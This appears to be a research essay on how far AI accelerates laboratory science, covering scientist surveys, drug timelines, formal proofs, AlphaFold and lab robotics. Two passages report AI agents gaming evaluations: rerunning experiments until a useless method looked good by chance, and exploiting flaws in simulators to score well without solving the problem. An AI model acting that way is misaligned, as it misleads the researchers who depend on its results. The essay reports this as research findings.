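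Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* says that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive to build and are still at an early stage. Many scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities, it adds, and a large increase in AI-generated hypotheses will lengthen the queue. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of automated facilities, which is far less than is spent on chips for AI research. Laboratories also have to build or adapt equipment for each kind of experiment, while the same chips can run almost any machine learning experiment.

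*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated research, similarly finds that AI can work more independently where a computer can run experiments and check the results quickly, and less so where claims depend on physical experiments or slow validation. Robots handle liquids, powders and standard plates well, so the strongest results come from cell-free chemistry, protein binding and powder synthesis. Animal studies, delicate surgery and experiments that need a new instrument are much harder to automate.

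### More experiments, fewer experiments or shorter ones

AI can raise the throughput of experiments, reduce the number that a question needs, or cut their latency. The laboratory cases differ in which of these they achieved:

| Case | AI's part | Physical part | Main gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini furnace recipes | Adapting three recipes | One hand-loaded furnace run for each film | Probably fewer runs, but no human comparison |
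| Bacterial gene transfer | Five ranked hypotheses | None; people had already done the experiments | None in this case |
| Liver fibrosis | Three drug choices | Tests on human liver cells | Fewer failed candidates, in a very small sample |
| OpenAI's protein binders | Shapes for hundreds of designs | Production and testing by Onava | Many candidates for each wait |
| A-Lab | Recipes, analysis and next steps | Robots mix, heat and measure powders | More experiments |
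| OpenAI and Ginkgo | Designs for six rounds of mixtures | Robots test thousands of mixtures per round | More experiments |

Gains in throughput are the best established, because samples are easy to count. Evidence that AI reduces the number of experiments matters more to forecasts of fast acceleration, but it is weaker because it requires knowing how many experiments people would have needed. The TREM2 contest did compare AI agents with people, and the agents did about as well.

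AI did not make a given physical process run faster in any of these cases. Cell-free production does save the time it takes to grow cells, but it does so by using a different method, which people had developed. That method also works only when the question is about the protein itself, not how a living cell responds to it.

Robots can, however, shorten the gaps between experiments, which helps most when the experiments are short. Suppose each experiment takes four hours and its result determines the next one. A person working eight hours a day, five days a week, can finish ten in a week, while a robot laboratory that never stops can finish 42. If each experiment is a two-week cell culture, starting the next round on a Saturday night instead of a Monday morning saves less than two days. Round-the-clock automation could therefore make some work in chemistry and materials several times as fast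 while hardly speeding up biology experiments that take weeks.

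## Surveys and drug pipelines on where research now waits

If AI speeds up the thinking in laboratory science but not the testing, scientists should end up with more ideas than they can test. Demonstrations are poor evidence of whether this happens, because developers choose which cases to publish. Surveys cover many laboratories, and drug projects, which end in years of trials, show how much a faster start shortens the whole project.

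### More hypotheses than tests

The most direct evidence comes from *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), which Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech released that September. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, classified a sample of 15 million anonymous interactions with Google's Gemini models, and listed 2,690 specialised AI models such as AlphaFold. They matched all three sources to a single list of scientific tasks.

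About 360,000 of the Gemini conversations probably concerned real research, according to DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Roughly 42 per cent of those were about quantitative analysis and modelling. Such records show what scientists ask AI to do, but only the survey asked what holds them up. DeepTech and Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, report these answers:

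| What scientists reported | Result |
|---|---|
| Time saved with AI | 6.9 hours a week on average |
| Main bottleneck moved downstream in the past two years, towards stages such as experiments and data collection | 44% |
| Growing backlog of untested hypotheses | 41% |
| Physical experiments and data collection are the main bottleneck now | 24% overall, 30% in physical sciences and engineering |
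| Checking AI output takes more than a tenth of the time saved | 89% of those who save time |
| Checking AI output takes more than a quarter of the time saved | 46% of those who save time |

This fits the predicted pattern, but more weakly than the headlines suggest. Physical experiments and data collection were the most common answer, but three-quarters of the scientists named some other bottleneck. The answers also don't separate delays that money could shorten from those it couldn't, a distinction that matters for forecasts. A scientist waiting for a free microscope and one waiting for mice to age could both say that experiments hold them up.

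A backlog can also grow while testing gets faster. In DeepTech's example, a group that used to have 10 promising ideas a month and test 8 of them now has 100 and can test 10. Testing has become 25 per cent faster, yet the number of ideas left untested each month has risen from 2 to 90.

The value of those 90 ideas depends on how well the group can choose among them. If better ranking doubles the share of tested ideas that are right, the same ten tests produce twice as many successes. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led the study, told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that it did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering. He is optimistic that AI can help rank them. The title alone of *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) gives some reason for doubt, because a tool for narrowing down the ideas waiting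 to be tested has to reject most of them.

### What happens to the time saved

Saving 6.9 hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33.1 hours, a speed-up of about 1.2. DeepTech reports that scientists put about a fifth of the saved time into running experiments and collecting data. Researchers in many fields already spent nearly 8 hours a week on this work. If these averages apply to the same people, AI has added about 1.4 hours, or roughly a sixth. Faster thinking can therefore raise the throughput of experiments a little, even without robots, by freeing the people who run them.

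Checking takes up part of the time saved, so someone who saves 6.9 hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with 5.2. Gamble reports that scientists in health and the life sciences spend the highest share of their saved time on validation. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, while a biologist may have to make a protein and test it in living cells. Zitnik's *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026) adds that biomedical tests are slow, costly and only partly informative, so one test may not settle whether the AI was right. In these fields, checking time overlaps with the experimental bottleneck, and adding the two would count the overlap twice.

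The time and money that testing takes may also influence which questions scientists choose. Nearly half of the scientists surveyed said AI encouraged them to take on safer, more incremental projects, and fewer than three in ten said it made them more willing to try risky ones. AI can most easily speed up projects that have plenty of data and a quick test. If scientists move towards these projects, the number of results could rise quickly while questions that take a long time to answer, such as what prevents a disease over twenty years, get less attention.

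All of these figures are self-reports, and people judge their own speed badly. In METR's first experiment, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but their tasks had taken 19 per cent longer. Google's team recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. To answer the questions about bottlenecks and backlogs, people had to compare the present with what they remembered from two or three years ago. Laboratories without AI might have reported growing backlogs too.

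Google sells Gemini, so it has a commercial interest in reporting the hours saved. The backlog finding is somewhat more believable because it is less useful to a company whose Co-Scientist system produces hypotheses. But Google also runs a robot laboratory, and a shortage of testing is a good argument for building more such laboratories.

### Usage records and a model built on them

Usage records, unlike surveys, do not rely on people's memory. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) classified 207,049 research sessions from August and September 2026 and compared them with estimates of how scientists spend their time. Gathering data takes an estimated 28.6 per cent of research time but made up only 11.5 per cent of Claude sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). Data analysis takes about as much time, 27.6 per cent,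 but made up 33.7 per cent of Claude sessions and 48.1 per cent of sessions on the programming tool Claude Code.

Anthropic also had a language model rate how well AI could do each task. Scientists hardly used Claude for the lowest-rated fifth, which includes most physical tasks, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). On 5,000 artificial transcripts with known answers, the sorting software identified the right field 83 per cent of the time and the right task 69 per cent. The larger weakness is that low use of a chatbot for bench work is unsurprising, and we can infer little from it about whether the experiments themselves have become faster or fewer.

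Anthropic then used an economic model to estimate how much AI could raise scientific output with the research budget held constant. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) gives the results:

| Scenario | Computational fields | Laboratory fields |
|---|---|---|
| Present AI, with widespread adoption | 1.96 times in computing, 2.02 in statistics | 1.41 times in chemistry |
| AI does every non-physical stage | 15 to 16 times | 3 to 4 times |

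These are scenarios, not measured gains, but they suggest that the lead of computational fields depends mostly on AI that does not exist yet. With present AI, the modeled gain in computing is 1.4 times the gain in chemistry. With full automation of the non-physical work, the ratio rises to about four to five.

Anthropic's laboratory figure of 3 to 4 is probably too high. Researchers in these fields spend about 40 per cent of their time on physical work, so Amdahl's law gives a maximum speedup of 1/0.4, or 2.5. (The biologists whom Hebenstreit and colleagues questioned put the share for their own studies at 27 per cent, which would give 3.7.) Anthropic's figure probably exceeds 2.5 because it assumes a constant budget, as does the earlier model by Benjamin Jones, one of the study's lead authors. Laboratories can then use the money they save on thinking to run more experiments, but the extra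 money cannot shorten every experiment.

The model does not fully count spending on equipment and materials. In machine learning that spending includes chips, so the figure of 15 to 16 may be too high for AI research as well.

OpenAI's researchers also found that scientists use AI mostly for work outside the laboratory. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists and found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and more often when the request needed greater expertise. In a survey, 98 per cent expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because they thought research tasks would take less time. If AI does not shorten the slow tasks, a field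 could gain much less than its scientists expect.

Spending also suggests what organisations think is scarce. DeepTech cites a Reuters report that Anthropic has built its own biology laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. In July 2026 the US National Science Foundation gave Northwestern University $20 million for a laboratory that scientists can use remotely. The plan is to make and characterise more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. Investments like these can reduce the backlog of untested proteins, but they can't shorten a five-year study of patients.

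### A materials experiment that nobody can use

None of these studies compares laboratories that have AI with similar ones that do not. A paper from November 2024 appeared to make such a comparison. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described a large American company that gave more than a thousand of its scientists an AI tool for designing materials, at randomly chosen times. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents.

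On 16 May 2025, after an internal review, MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had referred to the paper, now carries a note to that effect. Other articles from those months may still repeat the paper's numbers without a warning.

MIT does not trust the paper's data, so no reanalysis can recover a result. Other economists could have corrected a statistical mistake and perhaps found a smaller effect, but here any more cautious figure would be as baseless as the original 44 per cent. The paper's failure does not show that AI fails to help materials scientists. As before November 2024, no large randomised experiment in a working laboratory has tested the question.

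### Rentosertib from target to Phase 3

Drug projects leave a dated record. Rentosertib is a useful case because AI both identified its target, a protein called TNIK, and helped design the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed the pill to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason. Insilico says it took 18 months to get from the search for a target to a preclinical candidate, a molecule good enough to prepare for human trials. It announced the candidate in February 2021, so the search began around August 2019.

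| Milestone | Date | Months from start |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a target begins | About August 2019 | 0 |
| Preclinical candidate | February 2021 | 18 |
| First dose in a person | November 2021 | 27 |
| Phase 2a trial begins in China | April 2023 | 44 |
| First Phase 2a results | November 2024 | 63 |
| First patient in Phase 3 | September 2026 | 85 |
| Approval, if all goes well | Late 2029 to late 2030 | 121 to 133 |

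Phase 2a usually gives the first signs of whether a drug helps patients. When the trial started, GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported that it would treat four parallel groups for 12 weeks. The researchers mainly tested safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the 17 on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the groups were so small that the confidence intervals overlapped.

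Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico then skipped Phase 2b, a larger trial that would normally confirm the effect and the dose, and went straight to Phase 3 in China. The Phase 3 trial is conventional, with 320 patients taking either the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, according to Clinical Research News' *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years. Alex Zhavoronkov, Insilico's founder, says the company now needs 9 to 18 months to produce a candidate, but after that it moves at the same pace as other drug developers.

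Discovery took 18 months of a project that will last 121 to 133 months, or about 14 to 15 per cent of the total. Even if AI had found the target and the molecule in an afternoon, the whole project would have sped up by a factor of less than 1.2.

AI has probably already saved more than that. In a widely used 2010 model of the drug industry by Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly, getting from a known target to a candidate takes four and a half years. At that pace rentosertib would have taken three years longer, so AI may have cut the total time by a little over a fifth. This is a real gain for patients, but the timeline already reflects most of what faster discovery can contribute to a project like this one.

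The same dates suggest more room for acceleration in the years after discovery. Patients take the drug for 12 weeks in Phase 2a and 52 weeks in Phase 3, about 15 months in all. Even allowing for animal safety studies and early trials in volunteers, that is a small part of the 103 to 115 months between the candidate and approval. Almost two years passed between the first Phase 2a results and the first Phase 3 patient. Much of the time goes on recruiting patients, making the drug, raising money, planning and dealing with regulators. All of this work could be shortened, so Amodei has a point in expecting that trials could be much faster. But a better molecule does not shorten it by itself, and companies and regulators would have to change how they run trials.

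### Whether AI-found drugs succeed more often

Most drugs that enter human trials fail, and a failure in Phase 3 can waste seven years or more. Choosing better drugs to test could therefore matter more than discovering drugs faster. The industry group BIO calculated that from 2011 to 2020, 52 per cent of drugs passed Phase 1, 29 per cent of those passed Phase 2, 58 per cent of those passed Phase 3, and regulators approved 91 per cent of those that remained. At these rates, about one in 13 drugs that enter trials is approved.

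The best-known count of how AI-discovered drugs fare in trials comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024). By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 such drugs (88 per cent) had succeeded in Phase 1, and 4 of 10 had succeeded in Phase 2. The Phase 1 rate is far above the industry's and too high to be due to luck. Phase 1 mainly tests safety and how the body handles a drug, so the result suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that do well on both. Companies may also have chosen easier cases, such as well-understood targets.

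In Phase 2, where a wrong idea about the disease usually shows, 4 out of 10 drugs succeeded, which is little better than the industry's usual 29 per cent. At that rate, ten drugs would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. So far there is no good evidence that AI is better at picking what to treat.

Later results have been mixed. In May 2025 Recursion dropped REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, after early signs of benefit did not last. In December 2025 Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in Phase 3. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI-designed drug depends on the definition, because its designers relied heavily on physics-based simulation as well as machine learning. Insilico calls its Phase 3 trial the first for a drug from generative AI, a narrower category that has no Phase 3 results yet.

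If the 88 per cent rate held up and nothing else changed, about 13 per cent of drugs entering trials would reach patients instead of 8 per cent. Doubling the Phase 2 rate as well would raise that to about 26 per cent, or more than three times as many new medicines from the same number of drugs. Instant discovery, however, would have made rentosertib's project less than 20 per cent faster. Forecasts of a rapid run of cures therefore depend on AI that can predict which drugs work in people. Companies will learn whether AI can do this only as Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials finish. Treatment in rentosertib's Phase 3 trial lasts 52 weeks, so the full result cannot come before September 2027.

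## Comparing fields by how their ideas are tested

Drug companies will wait years to learn whether AI has chosen better molecules, because the molecules must be tested in patients. Mathematicians who write a proof in a formal language can have a computer check it in seconds. AI's results in 2026 were very uneven across this range, and the pattern bears on whether gains in software research will carry over to other fields. Laboratory sciences would probably speed up little if AI research is accelerating because its experiments run on computers. But if the reason is that its ideas are easy to check, some parts of biology could follow quickly, and some parts of AI research could lag.

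### From proof checkers to patients

Fields differ in how long a test takes, what it costs and how clearly the result settles the question:

| Kind of test | Time for one result | Main cost | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Seconds | Almost none | The formal statement is true |
| Running an algorithm | Seconds to hours | A little computing | It works on the cases tried |
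| Machine learning experiment | Hours to weeks | Chips | A gain at that scale, within the noise between runs |
| Simulation of a molecule or material | Often hours | Chips | The model of the material behaves as hoped |
| Cell-free or cell experiment | Hours to weeks | Materials, staff and equipment | An effect in a dish |
| Animal study | Months or more | Animals and their care | An effect in that species |
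| Clinical trial | Often years | Volunteers and medical staff | An effect in patients like those in the trial |

The order is approximate. Simulation comes after machine learning, although it can be faster, because a simulation is only a stand-in for what scientists want to know about. In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues compare three cases. A proof assistant confirms a result or returns a detailed error within seconds. A quantum calculation on a new material takes hours and gives only a proxy for the material's stability. Making the material can take months, and someone still has to interpret the result. In the life sciences, even quick tests have a minimum duration of hours to days, according to Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops*.

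The speed, cost and clarity of a field's tests do not always go together, and they can change. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that the cost of reading a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude. The cost of developing an approved drug, however, has roughly doubled every nine years over a long period, after inflation. Chemists got much better screening machines and design software during that time, but cheaper early tests did not bring down the total cost because clinical trials make up a large part of it.

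AI could make trials slower. If it finds treatments for narrower groups of patients, each trial has fewer people to recruit from. A team testing a drug that suits one patient in 20 has to screen about 20 times as many people to fill a trial of the same size. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI's acceleration of science to be "highly jagged", with fields that can check results on a computer advancing faster than the rest.

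Existing systems already fit that expectation. Of those classified in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, only nine complete the whole loop from idea to tested result. Seven check their results mechanically, such as by running a program. Only the developers' own account supports the claim that an eighth completes the loop. The ninth, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, is the only one that outsiders have validated with physical experiments, and it predates today's language models.

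### The machine-checked results of 2026

The year's most striking results came from fields at the top of the order. On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The problem is to decide whether any assignment of *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every assignment takes about 2^*n* steps. The hypothesis was that every algorithm needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, for some fixed *c* above zero.

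Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found its core on 16 October without human input. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, the number of variables. For example, an exponent of √*n* would give 2^10 steps for 100 variables instead of 2^100. That is still too slow to settle the open question of whether P equals NP.

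OpenAI's refutation came with a proof checked by the program Lean. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They did not have to run the algorithm on large problems, because the proof covers every problem size. Verifying and simplifying this surprising result took less time than many cell experiments do.

In November, OpenAI released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that multiplying two very large *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*^2.25 arithmetic operations (Andreas Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, 2026). Decades of work had lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. OpenAI had published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved the result again.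 The November paper, which formalises the exponent in Lean, adds the proof that no method can do better. No experiment could have established this, because it applies to every possible algorithm.

Some results were easy to check even without a formal proof. For example, the AI model Fable found a counterexample in three or more dimensions to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), called the counterexample extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. Search is most useful to a field when answers are hard to find but easy to recognise.

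After a proof checker accepts a proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim they had in mind, and then work out what the result means. Google DeepMind quotes Thang Luong, who leads its mathematics agent Aletheia, warning of "proof indigestion" as AI produces results faster than people can review them. In February 2026 Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished problems in the First Proof challenge, using a checker that works on proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Such a checker can handle more kinds of argument than Lean but gives less certainty.

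Applying a theorem can also require slower tests. Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in training a language model, so a faster method could speed up AI research. For matrices with 10,000 rows, reducing the exponent in the operation count from 2.37 to 2.25 would cut the number of operations about threefold if everything else were equal. But earlier methods with very low exponents had so much overhead that nobody used them in practice. The only way to find out whether a new method does better is to time it on real chips, which is an engineering experiment.

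### Physical experiments or clear verification

Mathematics is both non-physical and easy to check, so its success does not show which of the two properties matters. The useful cases are those in which the properties come apart:

| | Quick, clear test | Slow or unclear test |
|---|---|---|
| On a computer | Machine-checked proofs; making code faster | Open-ended machine learning research; methods meant for the largest models |
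| With physical materials | Yield of a cell-free protein mixture; protein binding | Identity of a new material; long-term effects in patients |

AI has done well with physical materials when tests gave clear results. GPT-5 improved Ginkgo's protein mixtures over six rounds because the robots could measure the yield directly, and general-purpose models now design proteins that bind to their targets. A-Lab's robots were fast, but the X-ray patterns used to identify their products could fit more than one compound, and critics concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials. In computer-based research, agents did all the engineering for two open-ended machine learning papers, but human reviewers rejected both.

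Clear ways to check answers explain this pattern better than the absence of physical experiments does. Impressive results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about research that lacks such checks, including much AI research.

A forecaster who expects fast acceleration could reply that a task that is slow to test can become quick to test. Mathematicians did this with an argument that used to need weeks of expert reading, by writing the proof in a formal language that a computer can check. AI might build similar tests for other work. It is much less certain that it can do so for a question about tumours or ageing, because the new test must be validated against the slow result it is meant to replace.

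Zitnik's account of biomedical research helps explain why the quality of a test matters. In mathematics and program search, AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and score each one with almost no effort, which has improved the best known answers to problems that had been open for decades. Biomedical AI, by contrast, has to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results.

Suppose an AI generates 10,000 candidates, of which one is right. A checker that tests one candidate per second without error would find it in under three hours. A laboratory test that wrongly passes one candidate in 100 would pass the right one along with about 100 wrong ones. A second, independent test would leave the right candidate and perhaps one wrong one, so the team would need a third. If each test takes two weeks and can be run on all the candidates at once, finding the answer would take six weeks.

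That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the mistakes are random. If a molecule looks good in a dish for a reason that does not apply in a living body, repeating the dish experiment will produce the same wrong result. More robots help with random noise, but only a different experiment, usually one further down the order, can reveal this kind of error.

Machine learning falls in the middle because some of its ideas are much easier to test than others. Engineers can check whether a change makes training code run faster almost as easily as they can check whether a program works. To learn whether a training method still helps at a hundred times the scale, they need a large and expensive run, and there is no agreed test for good research judgement. Noise is also a problem. In Epoch AI's failed-invention test, agents repeated nearly identical runs until a useless method could look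 good by chance.

The events of 2026 fit this middle position. AI settled famous problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, while agents in controlled tests of machine learning research produced almost nothing new. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, AI research is the first field to accelerate sharply. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast suggests that AI can help a great deal with the parts of AI research that are easy to check. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

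Comparing fields has limits because they differ in more than how their ideas are tested. AI companies train their models heavily on mathematics and code, partly because the answers are easy to check. Mathematics also needs no new data, and famous conjectures attract more attention than a modest gain in chemistry. A cleaner comparison would vary the feedback within a single field. Jaffe and Sherburn did this when they withheld the score on four machine learning tasks. The model's advantage over human experts disappeared, but four tasks were too few to rule out chance.

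Physical experiments still limit how cheaply and quickly ideas can be tested. In a project that Anthropic announced in September, about 950 AI agents searched a massive DNA database and found, mostly on their own, an enzyme system that resembles the gene-editing tool CRISPR. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that the company's experts do not know what the system does. The agents could search the sequences on a computer, but finding out what the enzymes do will take experiments.

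Better AI could speed up laboratory science by choosing experiments more wisely, replacing some with predictions, learning more from each result, or improving the robots and instruments. Progress in software research would help with some of these more than others.

### More capable general models

A more capable model could analyze a project's records and pick the experiment that would settle the question soonest. The laboratory would then need fewer experiments, though each would take as long as before. The best evidence for this possibility is that general-purpose models have become useful in protein design.

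Choosing the next experiment is still a weak point for AI agents. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) presents 20 tasks built for the company Gamow Labs from real laboratory records in drug discovery and genomics. Each task gives an agent the records that existed when a laboratory had to make a decision, without marking which ones matter. The agent has to commit to a next step, and graders score it against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the laboratory's actual decision.

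GPT-6 Astra met 40.8 per cent of the criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5 per cent, and three other models met between 18 and 30 per cent. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they showed they had the relevant knowledge, so they seem to have trouble noticing which fact matters. Further training might fix that sooner than it could fix a gap in what biologists know.

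A score of 41 per cent means that an agent met 41 per cent of the criteria, not that it made the right decision 41 per cent of the time. Reilly and colleagues also reworked any task that a model passed trivially, which lowers the scores by design, and each agent tried each task only once. More fundamentally, the laboratory's decision is not always the best one, so an agent with a better idea would lose marks. To show that an AI's choices save experiments, researchers would have to carry out both the AI's choice and the laboratory's and see which answered the question first.

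Astra took a median of 5 minutes per task and Opus about 35. This difference hardly matters if the chosen experiment takes two weeks. An agent could run for a whole day and still be worth using if it avoided one unnecessary round of experiments.

TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, asks what would happen if AI kept its present mix of strengths. This "current-shape AI" could know more, work faster, make fewer mistakes or have extra training in something ordinary such as robotics simulations, but it would not use significantly new architectures. TsviBT separates tasks that it might speed up tenfold, a hundredfold or more from tasks that it might speed up only slightly, such as designing novel experiments and understanding concepts.

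This division affects how much of a speedup in software research would carry over to biology. If AI makes searches and calculations a hundred times faster but barely improves the choice of experiments, biologists will still need about as many slow rounds of experiments. By Amdahl's law, biology would then gain little more from a model that searched a thousand times as fast. LabBench provides some evidence for the division, but only for a narrow set of decisions. Larger gains would need a different kind of AI, one better at choosing experiments, which a rapid acceleration of AI research might produce.

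### AlphaFold and predictions that replace a test

An accurate enough prediction can make an experiment unnecessary, saving both the work of running it and the wait for its results. AlphaFold is the best evidence that this can happen.

Before AlphaFold, a biologist who wanted to know a protein's shape usually had to determine it by experiment. In X-ray crystallography, one of the main methods, the researcher makes and purifies the protein, crystallises it, and works out the positions of its atoms from how X-rays scatter off the crystal. Some proteins' shapes remained unknown for years because researchers could not crystallise them. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours, and DeepMind has published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

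AlphaFold's success was possible partly because experimenters had already deposited about 170,000 protein structures in a public database, in a common format. The field also had an unusually good test in a contest held every two years, where competitors used protein sequences to predict shapes that experimenters had just determined but not yet released. In 2020, most of AlphaFold's predictions came close to the experimental answers. Bisht and colleagues stress that the problem had been formally stated for fifty years, with a clear standard for success. AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each part of a prediction, so researchers know where they still need an experiment.

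AlphaFold replaced many experiments that found the approximate shape of a stable protein. Experiments are still needed to show how the protein moves, what it does in a cell and what happens to a patient when a drug blocks it. Researchers who need exact atomic details, such as where a drug molecule sits, often still determine the structure by experiment, sometimes starting from the prediction. If finding a shape took one year of a twelve-year drug project, an instant prediction would make the project only 1.09 times as fast.

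Blekhman quotes Demis Hassabis describing AlphaFold as "a billion years of PhD time done in one year". The figure equals 200 million structures multiplied by five years of doctoral work each. It fairly conveys the scale, but nobody would have spent five years on most of those proteins, so AlphaFold saved far less research time than that. The main benefit is that biologists can now look up a protein's shape before deciding whether to study it.

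GNoME, another Google DeepMind system, is a less encouraging case. It predicted 2.2 million crystal structures, of which outside researchers had independently made 736 by the time the results were published. Most of the others had never been tried, so these figures do not give a success rate. Bisht and colleagues report that two materials scientists reviewed the proposals and found that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no practical use.

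The contest compared AlphaFold's predicted protein structures with structures that people had measured, while GNoME searched for crystals that were stable according to a calculation. A material can meet that calculated standard even if nobody can make it. Newer predictors can be judged mainly by whether their developers compared the predictions with results from the experiment they are supposed to replace.

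The main weakness of using model predictions to reduce lab work is unfamiliar cases. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that large biological models still struggle to predict the effects of viral mutations and to handle cases very different from their training data. Tools built for a specific task still outperform the large models at that task. New biology is often unlike what came before, so predictions tend to be least reliable where they would save the most work.

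Old records cannot fully replace new experiments. Hospital data can show that patients who took a certain drug lived longer, but doctors may have given the drug to healthier people. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want AI to use old data and simulations to narrow down the candidates, but not to replace the final test. They add that agents are good at finding flaws in a simulator that let them score well without solving the real problem. A more capable AI would search for these flaws more thoroughly, so the simulator has to improve as the AI does.

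### Learning from less data

Current AI systems need enormous amounts of data, and laboratory data is expensive. A system that learned more from each experiment would need fewer of them, for example ten where today's systems need a thousand. Forethought argues in a September 2026 article that a software intelligence explosion would probably produce such a system, and that a shortage of data would not delay the automation of most work for long.

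The central argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the method that trained it. A network trained on chess is bad at Go, but the AlphaZero learning algorithm trained networks that mastered each game. Researchers developed the transformer architecture for text, but it also works for images, sound and controlling robots. The human ability to learn evolved for life on the savannah, and people now use it for string theory. An AI company could therefore develop a better learning method on digital tasks, check it on very different digital tasks and a few physical ones, and expect it to work in the wider world.

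Forethought sees several ways AI could come to learn from data as efficiently as people do: better training from scratch, better learning from material the model reads while working, artificial training data and entirely new approaches. Today's language models have plenty of room to improve, since they learn from 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person ever processes. But Forethought is unsure how much more efficient training has become so far, and therefore whether training from scratch will reach the human level. The forecast also depends on an intelligence explosion happening, and Forethought accepts that relying on scale-dependent innovations could plausibly prevent one on fixed hardware.

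After an intelligence explosion, AI would still need examples of real work. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of recorded experience in each job. Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

For laboratory science, the argument supports a narrower conclusion. An AI trained on recordings of 1,000 technicians would learn how to handle cells, operate a microscope and recognise a contaminated dish. This could matter a lot, because much of that skill never appears in papers. But the AI could not learn the answers to open questions in biology this way, because the recordings would contain no results from experiments that nobody has done.

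The 300 years are also made up of many short periods. Adding observers produces more data in the same time, but it doesn't shorten the wait for a long-term result. If doctors follow 1,000 patients for four months, they collect more than 300 patient-years of data but learn nothing about what a drug does in the fifth year of use.

Some questions need many measurements, however good the analyst is. Suppose a drug reduces the share of patients who have a heart attack from 10 per cent to 8 per cent. A standard trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, because chance alone produces gaps of similar size in smaller groups. A better analyst cannot get a reliable answer by counting heart attacks among 50 patients, but might find an earlier sign to measure instead, such as a change in the arteries.

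Learning from less data could sharply cut the number of rounds of experiments when each one yields a lot of information, as in tuning a chemical process. Of the four routes, this one depends most on software research, so the case for gains carrying over from that research to laboratory science is strongest here. Forethought's examples show that learning methods transfer between very different kinds of task, but nobody has yet shown a new learning method reducing the number of experiments across a whole laboratory science.

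### Robots and instruments

Better robots handle samples faster and let a laboratory run more experiments. Better instruments can get more information out of the same experiment or make a new kind of experiment possible. AI can help with both by writing control software, designing parts and interpreting complicated signals.

NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026* notes that ordinary language models can now write code for liquid-handling robots, so biologists who cannot program can automate some of their work. The same scan found that laboratory robots were not widespread, and that even advanced laboratories usually needed a person to do some of the physical work. Even with better control code, someone still has to build, install and maintain any additional robots.

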